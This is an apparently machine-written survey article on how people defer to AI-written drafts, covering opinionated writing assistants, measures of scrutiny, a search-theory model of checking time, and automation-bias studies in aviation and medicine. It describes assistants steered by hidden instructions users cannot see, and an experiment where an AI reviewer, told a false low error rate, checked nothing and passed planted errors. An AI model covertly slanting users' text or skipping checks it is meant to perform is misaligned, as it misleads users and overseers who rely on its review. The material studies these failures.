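# Deference to AI-written drafts and opinionated writing assistants

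## What it means to defer to a draft, and how scrutiny is measured

Hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine their writing, according to Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Part of their work is now judging text that a model wrote, which they then edit, approve or sign. The text may contain facts that they could look up, or it may state their own opinions. Deference means adopting a draft, suggestion or answer because it was offered, with less checking than the person would otherwise do. Scrutiny is the effort a person spends testing the text against the facts or their own considered view. Researchers want to know whether a polished draft lowers scrutiny, and whether an assistant that leans to one side changes what its users write and think.

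Suppose a city lets residents decide how to spend part of its budget. In a survey, one resident ticks "facilities for children" and types a single line saying that a computer room at the community centre would help kids with their homework. A model turns this into a four-paragraph proposal for a room that opens on weekday evenings, relies on volunteer staff and takes its money from the parks budget. The proposal's polish makes it fluent, meaning easy to read and understand, whether or not it is true. The city's website asks her to approve or amend the draft, and she approves it.

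People have already proposed or built similar systems. *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025), a paper on participatory budgeting, describes a hypothetical resident called Ana, whose few words about a computer lab become a full proposal after an AI asks her some questions. The paper holds that Ana remains the author. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and Parkes (2023) describe a working process in which a model condenses people's free-form survey answers about abortion policy into a few opinion statements, and participants rate how well the statements represent them. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), also addresses how to predict which newly generated statements people would prefer, so that a model estimates their approval before they give it.

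The resident's approval shows that nothing she noticed in the text bothered her enough for her to change it. It doesn't show that she read to the end, or that she wants volunteers to run the room. She may never have thought about staffing before, and may agree now that she sees the idea. She may also have skimmed past the sentence about the parks budget, which she would have opposed if anyone had asked her directly.

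The city can't interpret her approval without knowing what she would have done with a different draft. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all drafts misstate the resident's view on something that matters to her. If she approves 95% of the faithful drafts and 90% of the unfaithful ones, her approval raises the chance that a given draft is faithful from 50% to about 51%. If she approves only 20% of the unfaithful ones, it raises the chance to about 83%, but the city sees the same click in both cases. Ratification, the formal approval of a text by a person or group as stating their view or decision, is rubber-stamping when they would have approved the text regardless of its content.

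### How a model's words get into a text

*A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (Lee, Gero and colleagues, 2024) defines a writing assistant as a computer system that helps people improve the quality and effectiveness of their writing, with anything from spelling checks to idea generation. It classifies assistants by the stage of writing they serve (planning, drafting or revision), by whether the user or the system starts the exchange, and by what the user does with the output. For a study of scrutiny, the amount of text that arrives at once also matters a great deal.

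Inline completion delivers a draft in small pieces. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built an editor that works this way for the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. A suggestion began to appear in grey, letter by letter, about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing, and the writer accepted it one word at a time with the tab key. Writers using inline completion make many small decisions, often before they have finished working out what they want to say.

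With rewriting, the person writes a text first and the model returns an altered version. Röttger and colleagues had models "improve" or "rewrite" a writer's own paragraph without changing its length. The writer can compare the result with her original, but she has to do so carefully. *MindCopilot* (2026), a paper on evaluating co-writing systems, gives the example of a sentence that loses its opening words, "Some studies suggest". The topic and wording hardly change, but the claim is no longer tentative.

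A full draft is a complete text that a model produces for a person to edit, approve or reject. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of an email tool built for people playing the part of legislators' staff. In one version, the writer typed a symbol and chose among five candidate sentences. In the other, she pressed a button and a whole reply to the constituent appeared in the editor. A writer given a whole reply can change anything in it, but its points are already in order when she starts, and she has to think for herself of anything it omits.

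### How an assistant comes to favour one side

An opinionated assistant is one whose suggestions support one side of a question more often than the other, by design or by accident. Training is one source of the slant, because models absorb the views that dominate their training text. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, point out that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to offer some examples and framings rather than others. Developers then train models further towards output that human raters like. Röttger and colleagues suspect that raters like text that seems confident and upbeat. That preference isn't partisan, but it could still make a lukewarm supporter of a policy sound like a firm one.

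Instructions that the user never sees are a more direct source of an assistant's opinion. Jakesch and colleagues inserted a request to explain why social media is good for society (or, for another group, bad) before the participant's text. The server added this line before the model generated a suggestion and removed it before the suggestion reached the screen. The model still tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted another instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. A company could do the same in a commercial product, and its users could not easily find out. The layout of the interface can also steer a writer. *Deceptive Patterns of Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (2024) adapts known manipulative design techniques to writing tools, without claiming that any particular product uses them.

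Often nobody intends the slant. Jakesch and colleagues note that a model may be opinionated by accident, and that its opinions may vary with the user, the product and the context. No one at the city told the model to prefer volunteers. It may have picked up the preference from training text in which many community proposals mention them. The effect on the resident is the same as if the slant were deliberate, but the city is less likely to notice it because there is no instruction to find.

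### Warranted deference and overreliance

Deferring to a draft is warranted when drafts of that kind are usually right, checking takes a lot of effort compared with the harm a mistake would do, and the person has grounds for believing both. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives an error rate below which checking a draft isn't worth the effort. The person can know how often the drafts are wrong only if somebody has checked a fair number of them.

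Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance more broadly, as any reliance beyond what a model's capabilities warrant. Under the narrower definition, a sensible person will sometimes overrely. If an editor approves a thousand drafts without reading them and one is wrong, she has overrelied on that one, but her habit may still have been reasonable.

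Raees and Papangelis's review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a stricter standard than Lijo does. Appropriate reliance, in their account, requires that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, even if her results are good. The disagreement is partly about what one wants to know. Lijo's standard seems better for judging how the editor spends her time. But average accuracy is not enough for a city that treats the resident's approval as evidence of her opinion, because she must be able to notice a draft that misstates it.

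In research on automated aids, automation bias is the tendency to use an automated output as a substitute for one's own search and judgement. It leads to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong output, and omission errors, in which she misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. The resident would make a commission error if she approved a false figure for the cost of the computers, and an omission error if the room had no wheelchair access and she overlooked this because the draft did not point it out.

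The cost of the computers has a ground truth, which someone can check by calling a supplier. Whether the money should come from parks has no ground truth, so the standard for that sentence is the resident's considered view, the one she would hold after thinking about it. This standard is much harder to work with because she may not have a view yet, and reading the draft may give her one. If she ends up agreeing with the draft, her answer will look the same whether she deferred to it or it gave her a good reason. Many real drafts mix facts and opinions within a sentence, so one person can check the figures carefully and accept the priorities without scrutiny.

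### The measures and their weaknesses

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of drafts or suggestions that people accept. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that it cannot distinguish people who relied on the machine from people who already agreed with it. No particular rate is correct in itself, either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several reasons researchers call acceptance excessive. The acceptance rate may exceed the system's accuracy. If 80 of 100 suggestions are right and a person accepts 95, at least 15 of those she accepted are wrong. She may also accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. Or the suggestions may lead her into errors she would have avoided alone more often than they prevent errors she would have made.

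That last comparison requires people to answer before they see the advice. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore answered, saw the machine's answer, and could then revise their own. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is how far a person moves towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the advice and their first answer. Röttger and colleagues did something similar for opinions. Writers rated their agreement with a political proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph before they saw the model's version. This makes the test less realistic, since a writer who has just set out her own case is better prepared to judge a draft than the resident who typed one line.

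Researchers also measure how much people edit, often with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. But this distance is a poor measure of how much thought an edit took. In an example from *MindCopilot*, a draft gives the temperature of an experiment as 273 kelvin when it was 298. Correcting it means changing only two characters, but the editor has to know the temperature or look it up. A person can also replace half the adjectives in a draft without checking any of its claims. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) proposes a measure based on data compression, which accounts for changes to whole stretches of text. *MindCopilot* argues that compression-based distances barely change when one laboratory method is swapped for another.

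Even a perfect measure of editing would leave a larger problem unsolved. The table below gives invented figures for three people who each review 100 drafts of their own opinions.

| Reviewer | Drafts that misstate her view | Drafts she edits | Misstatements she corrects | Misstatements she approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied reader | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Careless reader | 30 | 5 | 1 | 29 |
| Restyler | 30 | 60 | 3 | 27 |

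The satisfied reader checks everything and finds little to change, while the careless reader checks almost nothing. Both edit 5 drafts in 100, so they look the same in a log that records only edits. The restyler edits twelve times as often as either, mostly to make the prose sound more like her own, and still approves nearly as many misstatements as the careless reader. So a low edit rate is worrying only if there is some reason to think the drafts needed more editing, and the log contains no evidence of that.

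Reviewing time can mislead as a measure of scrutiny, although it looks like a more direct sign of effort. Lijo describes two analysts who receive the same model-written brief, with figures drawn from three companies' filings. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. But six minutes would have been enough for a reader who already knew the figures, and half an hour with the document open may include interruptions such as a phone call. Lijo's answer is to have an independent auditor count the mistakes left in finished texts from people who worked with the model and people who worked without it. The auditor does not know which group each text came from.

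Planting errors in a draft to see whether reviewers catch them comes closest to measuring scrutiny, because the experimenter knows what there was to find. But the planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make. If they are too frequent, an attentive participant will learn to be suspicious, and the study will measure more vigilance than ordinary drafts would produce. A reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error, so the number caught means little unless the study also counts her objections to clean drafts. In an opinion draft, the error has to contradict something the person said earlier, and she may let it stand because she has changed her mind.

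Attitude shift is a change in the opinion a person reports in a survey, which can differ from the opinion in the text she produced, since she may sign a sentence she still disagrees with. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether social media was good for society only after the writing task, and placed other questions in between to make people less likely to give the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. Researchers using this kind of design have to infer the shift from differences between randomly assigned groups, because they have no earlier answer from the same person. Attitude shift is also weak evidence of how closely someone scrutinized a draft, because a careful reader can be persuaded too.

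The remaining option is self-report, which means asking people whether they checked, trusted the system or were influenced by it. Raees and Papangelis stress the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. A person may distrust a tool that her job requires her to use. People also cannot report an influence they did not notice. Bhat and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on memory by replaying each writing session to the participant during the interview and asking about particular moments. This helps people recall what they did more than why they did it.

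### What each kind of evidence can establish

A formal model shows what follows from stated assumptions, such as how much a person should check if she knows the error rate. People may not behave that way, so Lijo labels the model's results as predictions.

Experiments with random assignment can establish average causal effects for the people and tasks studied. If one group sees slanted suggestions and another sees none, chance alone should not produce a large difference between them. The average does not show which individuals the suggestions affected, because nobody can be in both groups at once. Participants are also rarely the people of most interest. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writers with more at stake might read an AI draft more closely and edit it more than their participants did.

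Field records, such as the logs of an office that uses AI drafts, come from real work with real consequences. They usually lack a comparison group and seldom include an independent check of whether the drafts were right. They can also look normal when review has stopped. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) says that when reviewers have more cases than they can handle, the institution keeps up its output through "a flow of formal approval rather than substantive review". *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises inspectors to look at rejection rates, correction rates and the time reviewers spend, and to read individual cases as well, because a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good.

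Surveys reach far more workplaces than experiments and can show how people use drafts where no logs exist, but they rely on self-reports. When nine in ten employees tell a pollster that they check AI drafts before sending them, they may be describing what they do or what they know they are supposed to do.

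## How much checking a draft deserves: a simple model

Checking a draft takes time, and most of that time is wasted if most drafts are right. Lijo treats deciding how long to check as a search problem. Search theory began with the US Navy's attempts to find hostile submarines efficiently during the Second World War, according to *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026). Bernard Koopman, one of its founders, completed a three-part account of it in *The Theory of Search* (1957). He worked out how to divide a limited amount of searching among the places where a target might be. Lijo's model is the special case with only one place to search, the draft, which may contain no errors.

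### The threshold and the best checking time

The model assumes that a draft has one defect that matters with probability q, and otherwise none. The reviewer decides beforehand to check for V minutes. If there is a defect, she finds it with probability 1 − exp(−V/k), where k is the average number of minutes it takes to find one. This curve follows if every moment of looking has the same chance of success. *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory* (Pierce, 1978) shows that a series of separate looks, each equally likely to succeed, gives the same curve. When k is 5, five minutes of checking catch 63% of defects and ten minutes catch 86%.

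A defect that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that she misses costs c minutes later, and often somebody else pays. She wants to minimise the expected total of checking, repairs and damage. Catching a defect saves c − R minutes, and at the start her chance of catching one is q/k per minute, so the first minute of checking saves about q(c − R)/k minutes. That is worth a minute of her time only if q is above a threshold:

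q∗ = k/(c − R)

Above the threshold she should start checking, but each further minute saves less than the one before, because she has probably found the defect by now if there is one. After V minutes, the saving per minute has shrunk by a factor of exp(−V/k). She should stop when it falls to one minute per minute, which happens at:

V = k ln(q/q∗)

Lijo's example has k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed defect takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts are defective, the reviewer should check each one for about 12 minutes. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 are defective, and she misses between eight and nine of them.

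If the AI improves until only 2% of its drafts are defective, the best checking time drops to about four minutes, but she still misses between eight and nine defective drafts per 1,000. Above the threshold, a better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of defective drafts she misses, because she checks less and this fully offsets the improvement.

To use the threshold, she has to know q. Lijo calculates that it would take 352 audited drafts with no defects to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.85%. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for organisations, in which experts judge AI outputs on pilot tasks before the organisation releases any output unreviewed.

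### Trusting the draft too much

Suppose that 10% of drafts are defective but the reviewer believes that only 1% are. She therefore checks each draft for 50 seconds, which catches 15% of the defects and misses about 85 per 1,000 drafts, ten times as many as before. She saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs but loses about 46 to the extra missed defects, a net loss of about 33.5 minutes. In general, if she underestimates the error rate by a factor of m and still does some checking, she loses k(m − 1 − ln m). Overestimating the rate by a factor of ten would lose her only about seven minutes, so it is the less harmful mistake.

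Experience may not correct the reviewer in Lijo's example. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models a person's belief about an assistant's reliability as a weighted average of what she was told and the share of its answers that turned out to be right. But in Trattner's setting she sees the correct answer after every item, and Lijo's reviewer doesn't. In her 50 seconds the reviewer finds a defect in about 1.5% of drafts, and if she assumes that the others were fine, her estimate of 1% will look roughly right.

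Lijo tested how AI reviewers respond when they are given a false error rate for the drafts they check. A Claude model checked short briefs, written by another Claude model, that gave nine financial figures for three companies. According to the prompt, looking up a line in the companies' filings took 3 minutes, and a missed error would lose ten hours. In the main comparison, Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When it gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI remarked that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

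These results aren't evidence about people, because the reviewer was a single AI model. The prompt stated its costs and it did the arithmetic, which few people do before they approve a text. It also didn't follow the formula closely. When the prompt gave the true rate, it nearly always checked every line or none. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a weakness of AI reviewers that planted errors hide. If the checker and the drafter tend to fail in the same ways, the checker will miss the errors that the drafter is most likely to make.

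### Two ways polish could do harm

Lijo's model doesn't include how fluently a draft is worded, but fluent wording could affect two of the quantities it does include. This is an inference from the model, and experiments would need to test whether either effect occurs in real readers.

The reviewer may expect fewer errors in a polished draft because she takes good prose as a sign of careful work, as she reasonably might with a human colleague. That would be harmless if an AI's better-written drafts were also more accurate. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on doing economic theory with AI agents, gives a small counterexample. Its author ranked three AI-assisted theory papers by how finished they looked and by how thoroughly they had been verified, and the rankings didn't match. The author acknowledges that three papers can't establish a correlation.

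Polish may also make errors slower to find, which means a larger k. Clumsy drafts sometimes contain visible signs of a mistake, such as a sentence that contradicts the one before it, and polished drafts contain fewer. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, argues that a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Checking whether a growth process is exponential or logistic takes roughly the same skill as choosing the right model in the first place. But polish could also make errors faster to find, since a clear sentence is easier to compare with its source than a muddled one.

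The table applies the formulas to a 10% error rate. The last column adds up checking, repairs and damage.

| Reviewer's situation | Minutes of checking | Defects missed per 1,000 drafts | Expected total minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the error rate; k = 5 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 18 |
| Believes the error rate is 1%; k = 5 | 0.8 | 85 | 52 |
| k has doubled to 10, and she hasn't noticed | 12.3 | 29 | 31 |
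| k has doubled to 10, and she knows it | 17.7 | 17 | 29 |

If she believes the draft has fewer errors, she spends less time checking it. If errors take longer to find, she checks for the same time if she hasn't noticed the change, and for longer if she has, at least at first. She should start to cut back only when errors take more than about 22 minutes to find, and should stop checking altogether when they take 59. An experiment that records both checking time and missed errors might therefore distinguish the two effects. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, though, because people also read polished text faster.

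Trattner models the chance that a person checks a claim at all as a single function, which falls as the assistant seems more reliable and as the check takes more effort. A moderate increase in effort makes people check for longer in Lijo's model, but makes them less likely to check in Trattner's. Which model is more accurate may depend on whether the reviewer has already started reading.

The remedy depends on which effect is at work. Telling reviewers the true error rate would help if they have misjudged it, but it wouldn't make a well-hidden error easier to see. Linking each claim to its source might help with that.

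### When many people approve one text

So far the reviewer has counted all the damage from a missed defect as her own. Suppose instead that thirty residents sign a joint statement, and that a missed defect would make them lose 20 minutes each, or 600 minutes in total. For a resident who counts only her own lost time, c is 20 and the threshold is 5/(20 − 10), or 50%, so checking is worthwhile for her only if more than half of such drafts are defective.

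At an error rate of 10%, she loses an average of two minutes by not checking the draft, so it would make no sense for her to spend 12 minutes checking it. If nobody checks, the thirty residents together lose an average of 60 minutes, and one person's 12 minutes of checking would cut that total to about 18. But because each resident is acting rationally by not checking, the statement goes unchecked.

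Anthony Downs made the same argument about voters in *Economic Theory of Political Action* in the 1950s, and it became known as rational ignorance. He argued that a citizen's single vote almost never decides an election, so even a small effort to become informed outweighs the expected benefit. She would benefit from other voters being well informed, whether or not she was. The resident has more reason to make an effort than Downs's voter, because she can get a mistake corrected if she finds one. If changing the statement took a majority, finding a mistake might achieve nothing.

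Downs applied the argument to opinions as well as facts. In a passage from *An Economic Theory of Democracy* that the blog Cafe Hayek (2017) reproduces, he writes that the individual voter "refuses to get enough information to discover his true views", so the election result fails to reflect what people really consent to. A statement signed by thirty people has the same defect if none of them examined it. Downs also observed that persuaders can move uncertain voters by supplying a biased selection of true facts, and whoever controls the draft is in a good position to do that.

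People sometimes inform themselves, and Downs lists rational reasons to do so, such as enjoying it or wanting to influence others. A resident may also care far more about having her name on the statement than her one-thirtieth share of the damage would suggest. But each signatory may assume that someone else has read the text closely, which would also lower her believed error rate.

An employer could try to solve the problem by penalizing reviewers for missed defects or rewarding them for accuracy, but this gets expensive as the AI improves. In Lijo's example, a reviewer has a reason to check only if missing a defect would lose her more than R + k/q minutes. That threshold is 60 minutes when 10% of drafts are defective, and 5,010 minutes, or more than ten working days, when 0.1% are. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay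 depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rare. They propose planting errors at a known rate and paying a bonus for correcting them, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI makes errors of its own.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found the problem earlier for simpler payment schemes. They conclude that a rational manager may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

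### Other models of delegation and checking

Lijo assumes that the AI has already written the draft. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also lets the worker decide whether to use AI. In this model, she does best by handing over either the whole task or none of it, so a slight difference in skill can switch her from doing the work herself to passing on AI output unchecked. The institution usually loses more from a failure than she does, so her best choice can result in worse work for the institution. Even better checking skills can lower the quality of the work if they lead her to delegate while she still misses too many errors. Overestimating the AI makes these losses larger and more common.

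As an illustration, Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases. With AI help, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched the experts in 36.8%. The fitted model implies that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors, but one person's results don't test the theory.

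In both of these models, a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate and bears the full consequences of mistakes has no reason to regret using it. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show that advice can make decisions worse even when the reviewer understands exactly how reliable it is. In their example, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and low-risk patients a little, but harms a third group. Without advice, the clinician is uncertain enough to run tests. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, and her treatment decisions then get worse on average. The patients bear the loss, while the clinician is no worse off by her own reckoning because she saves the effort of testing.

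Under their assumptions about the cost of information, this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, such as a draft being either sound or defective. It can happen with three, and real drafts can go wrong in many ways.

### Where the assumptions fail for opinion drafts

The exact formulas depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that for a detection curve of any shape, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower never has reason to check more. The proof assumes that she weighs the effort of checking against the stakes, as people do in at least one experiment that Lijo cites. It also assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters and that any repair leaves it sound.

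Those assumptions suit a brief full of company figures much better than a statement of someone's opinion. An opinionated assistant may tilt ten sentences slightly, none of them enough to be worth rewriting. If the resident from the budget example does rewrite the sentence about volunteers, the rest of the proposal may still depend on volunteers. She may also "correct" a sentence that had her view right, which the model doesn't allow for. And if the draft leaves out the point she cares about most, that error isn't in any sentence she checks.

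In Lijo's model, more time always improves the chance of finding the defect, because the truth stays fixed while she looks. But the resident had no settled view about volunteers before she read the draft. The longer she spends with it, the more natural its proposal may seem, so extra reading could make a misstatement harder to notice.

The harm from a missed defect is just as uncertain. If a figure is wrong, someone may complain to the person who approved it. If the draft misstates the resident's priorities, the city may never find out, and then neither she nor anyone else will learn how often such drafts are wrong.

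## Experiments with automated aids in cockpits and clinics

Researchers measured deference to machines long before language models could draft text. Early experiments used computers that monitored instruments and recommended actions, and later ones used software that read medical images. In both settings the experimenters knew the right answers, so they could count errors directly instead of using edits or reading time to infer how closely people checked the machine's output.

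### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people performing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep their aircraft aligned with a moving target, pressed a button when it passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

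The researchers told the aided students that the aid might miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. They also described the aid as highly reliable, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Each student faced 100 events over eight flights. The aid failed to announce six of them, and on another six it gave a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted.

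Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it 65% of the time, and only one student never did. These commission errors can't be compared with the unaided group, because students without the aid had no bad advice to follow.

According to the 1999 abstract, unaided participants outperformed aided ones, but that holds only for the events on which the aid failed. In Skitka's averages for the whole task, aided participants did better. The middle row of the table follows from the other two by subtraction.

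| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about six where it didn't. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed about 20% of the time, it would no longer have been useful. Measuring only overall accuracy can therefore miss automation bias completely.

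The aid announced 94% of events, but the students estimated afterwards that it had announced about 81%, so too much faith in the aid doesn't explain the average student's errors. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who overestimates the error rate checks more than she needs to, but these students checked too little. Differences between students fit the model better. Those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, according to the labels in Skitka's table of correlations, although her text describes the opposite relationship. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

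### Limited attention

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. They distinguished complacency, the tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, the tendency to adopt it without independent verification. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both by how people divide limited attention. The flight task fits this account well. Steering needed constant attention, every glance at the gauges took some away, and an aid that was usually right gave the students a reason to keep their eyes on the target.

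If the problem is inattention, expertise should offer only limited protection. A pilot understands an engine gauge better than a student does, but that helps only if she looks at it, and years of reliable equipment have given her reasons not to. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display showed a false message about an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

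The pilots might have looked at the other indicators and disbelieved them, or they might never have looked. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with a study that involved no flying. Seventy students read about an emergency in which the computer indicated a problem with one engine and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. Each question included the reliability of both sources. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed bad instructions because they failed to check the gauges. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since nobody tracked where the simulator students were looking.

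In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students used an aid with the same kinds of failure. Some learned that they could verify its instructions, others learned that they must, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Neither the order to verify nor the on-screen reminder made a reliable difference.

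Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors. That makes sense if attention is the problem, because a forewarned person can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts her to check when the aid misses an event. Practice could even make these errors more common, since someone who works with a mostly reliable aid will find that most of her checks were unnecessary and may learn to check less often.

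Two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone, even though both members were responsible for monitoring. One possible cause is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, and Skitka's team suspected that people might loaf when their partner is a computer. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes a factory version of this situation, in which people searched circuit boards for defects either alone or after a robot had inspected them. A person reviewing an AI draft is in much the same position as the people who inspected boards after the robot.

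### Radiologists and pathologists

Medical researchers encountered the problem with older software that marked suspicious areas on scans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had caught unaided. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of how often automation bias occurs and what makes it better or worse, mainly in systems that support clinical decisions. They concluded that excessive reliance may lead clinicians to adopt incorrect judgements.

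*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

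| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, so part of each gap may reflect the help from right suggestions rather than the harm from wrong ones. The ten correct cases at the start also taught the readers to trust a system that was then wrong 30% of the time.

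Experts were less swayed by the AI in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable with or without the AI. But the study had only nine readers, and each of these percentages is based on 30 readings.

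Whether advice is labeled as coming from an AI may not matter much. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people, some of it labeled as AI advice, and inaccurate advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy regardless of the label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general willingness to follow advice.

People who agree with a wrong AI aren't always deferring to it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the final diagnosis matched its error in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologists had already been wrong when they diagnosed the case without help, so the 78% rate of agreement with AI errors overstates overreliance. They switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one only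 12 times, and they corrected 477 of their own errors with AI help. People can therefore err on the same cases as an AI, just as a second AI can.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample before they saw the AI's estimate. The study looked at whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts crossed that line to agree with the AI. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38. The wrong switches made up about 7% of all assessments, but this isn't the rate at which the experts accepted wrong advice, because the AI was right in some of the 560. The result is still far less dramatic than the mammogram finding, perhaps because the experts had already committed themselves to an estimate. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

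### Physicians with flawed advice from a language model

Recent trials of language models are closer to the problem of judging a draft, because the models give advice in sentences, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The model is now old, but its age matters little here because the researchers introduced the errors themselves.

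Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. If the entire loss in reasoning scores came from the three cases with altered recommendations, it would be about 28 points on each. Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

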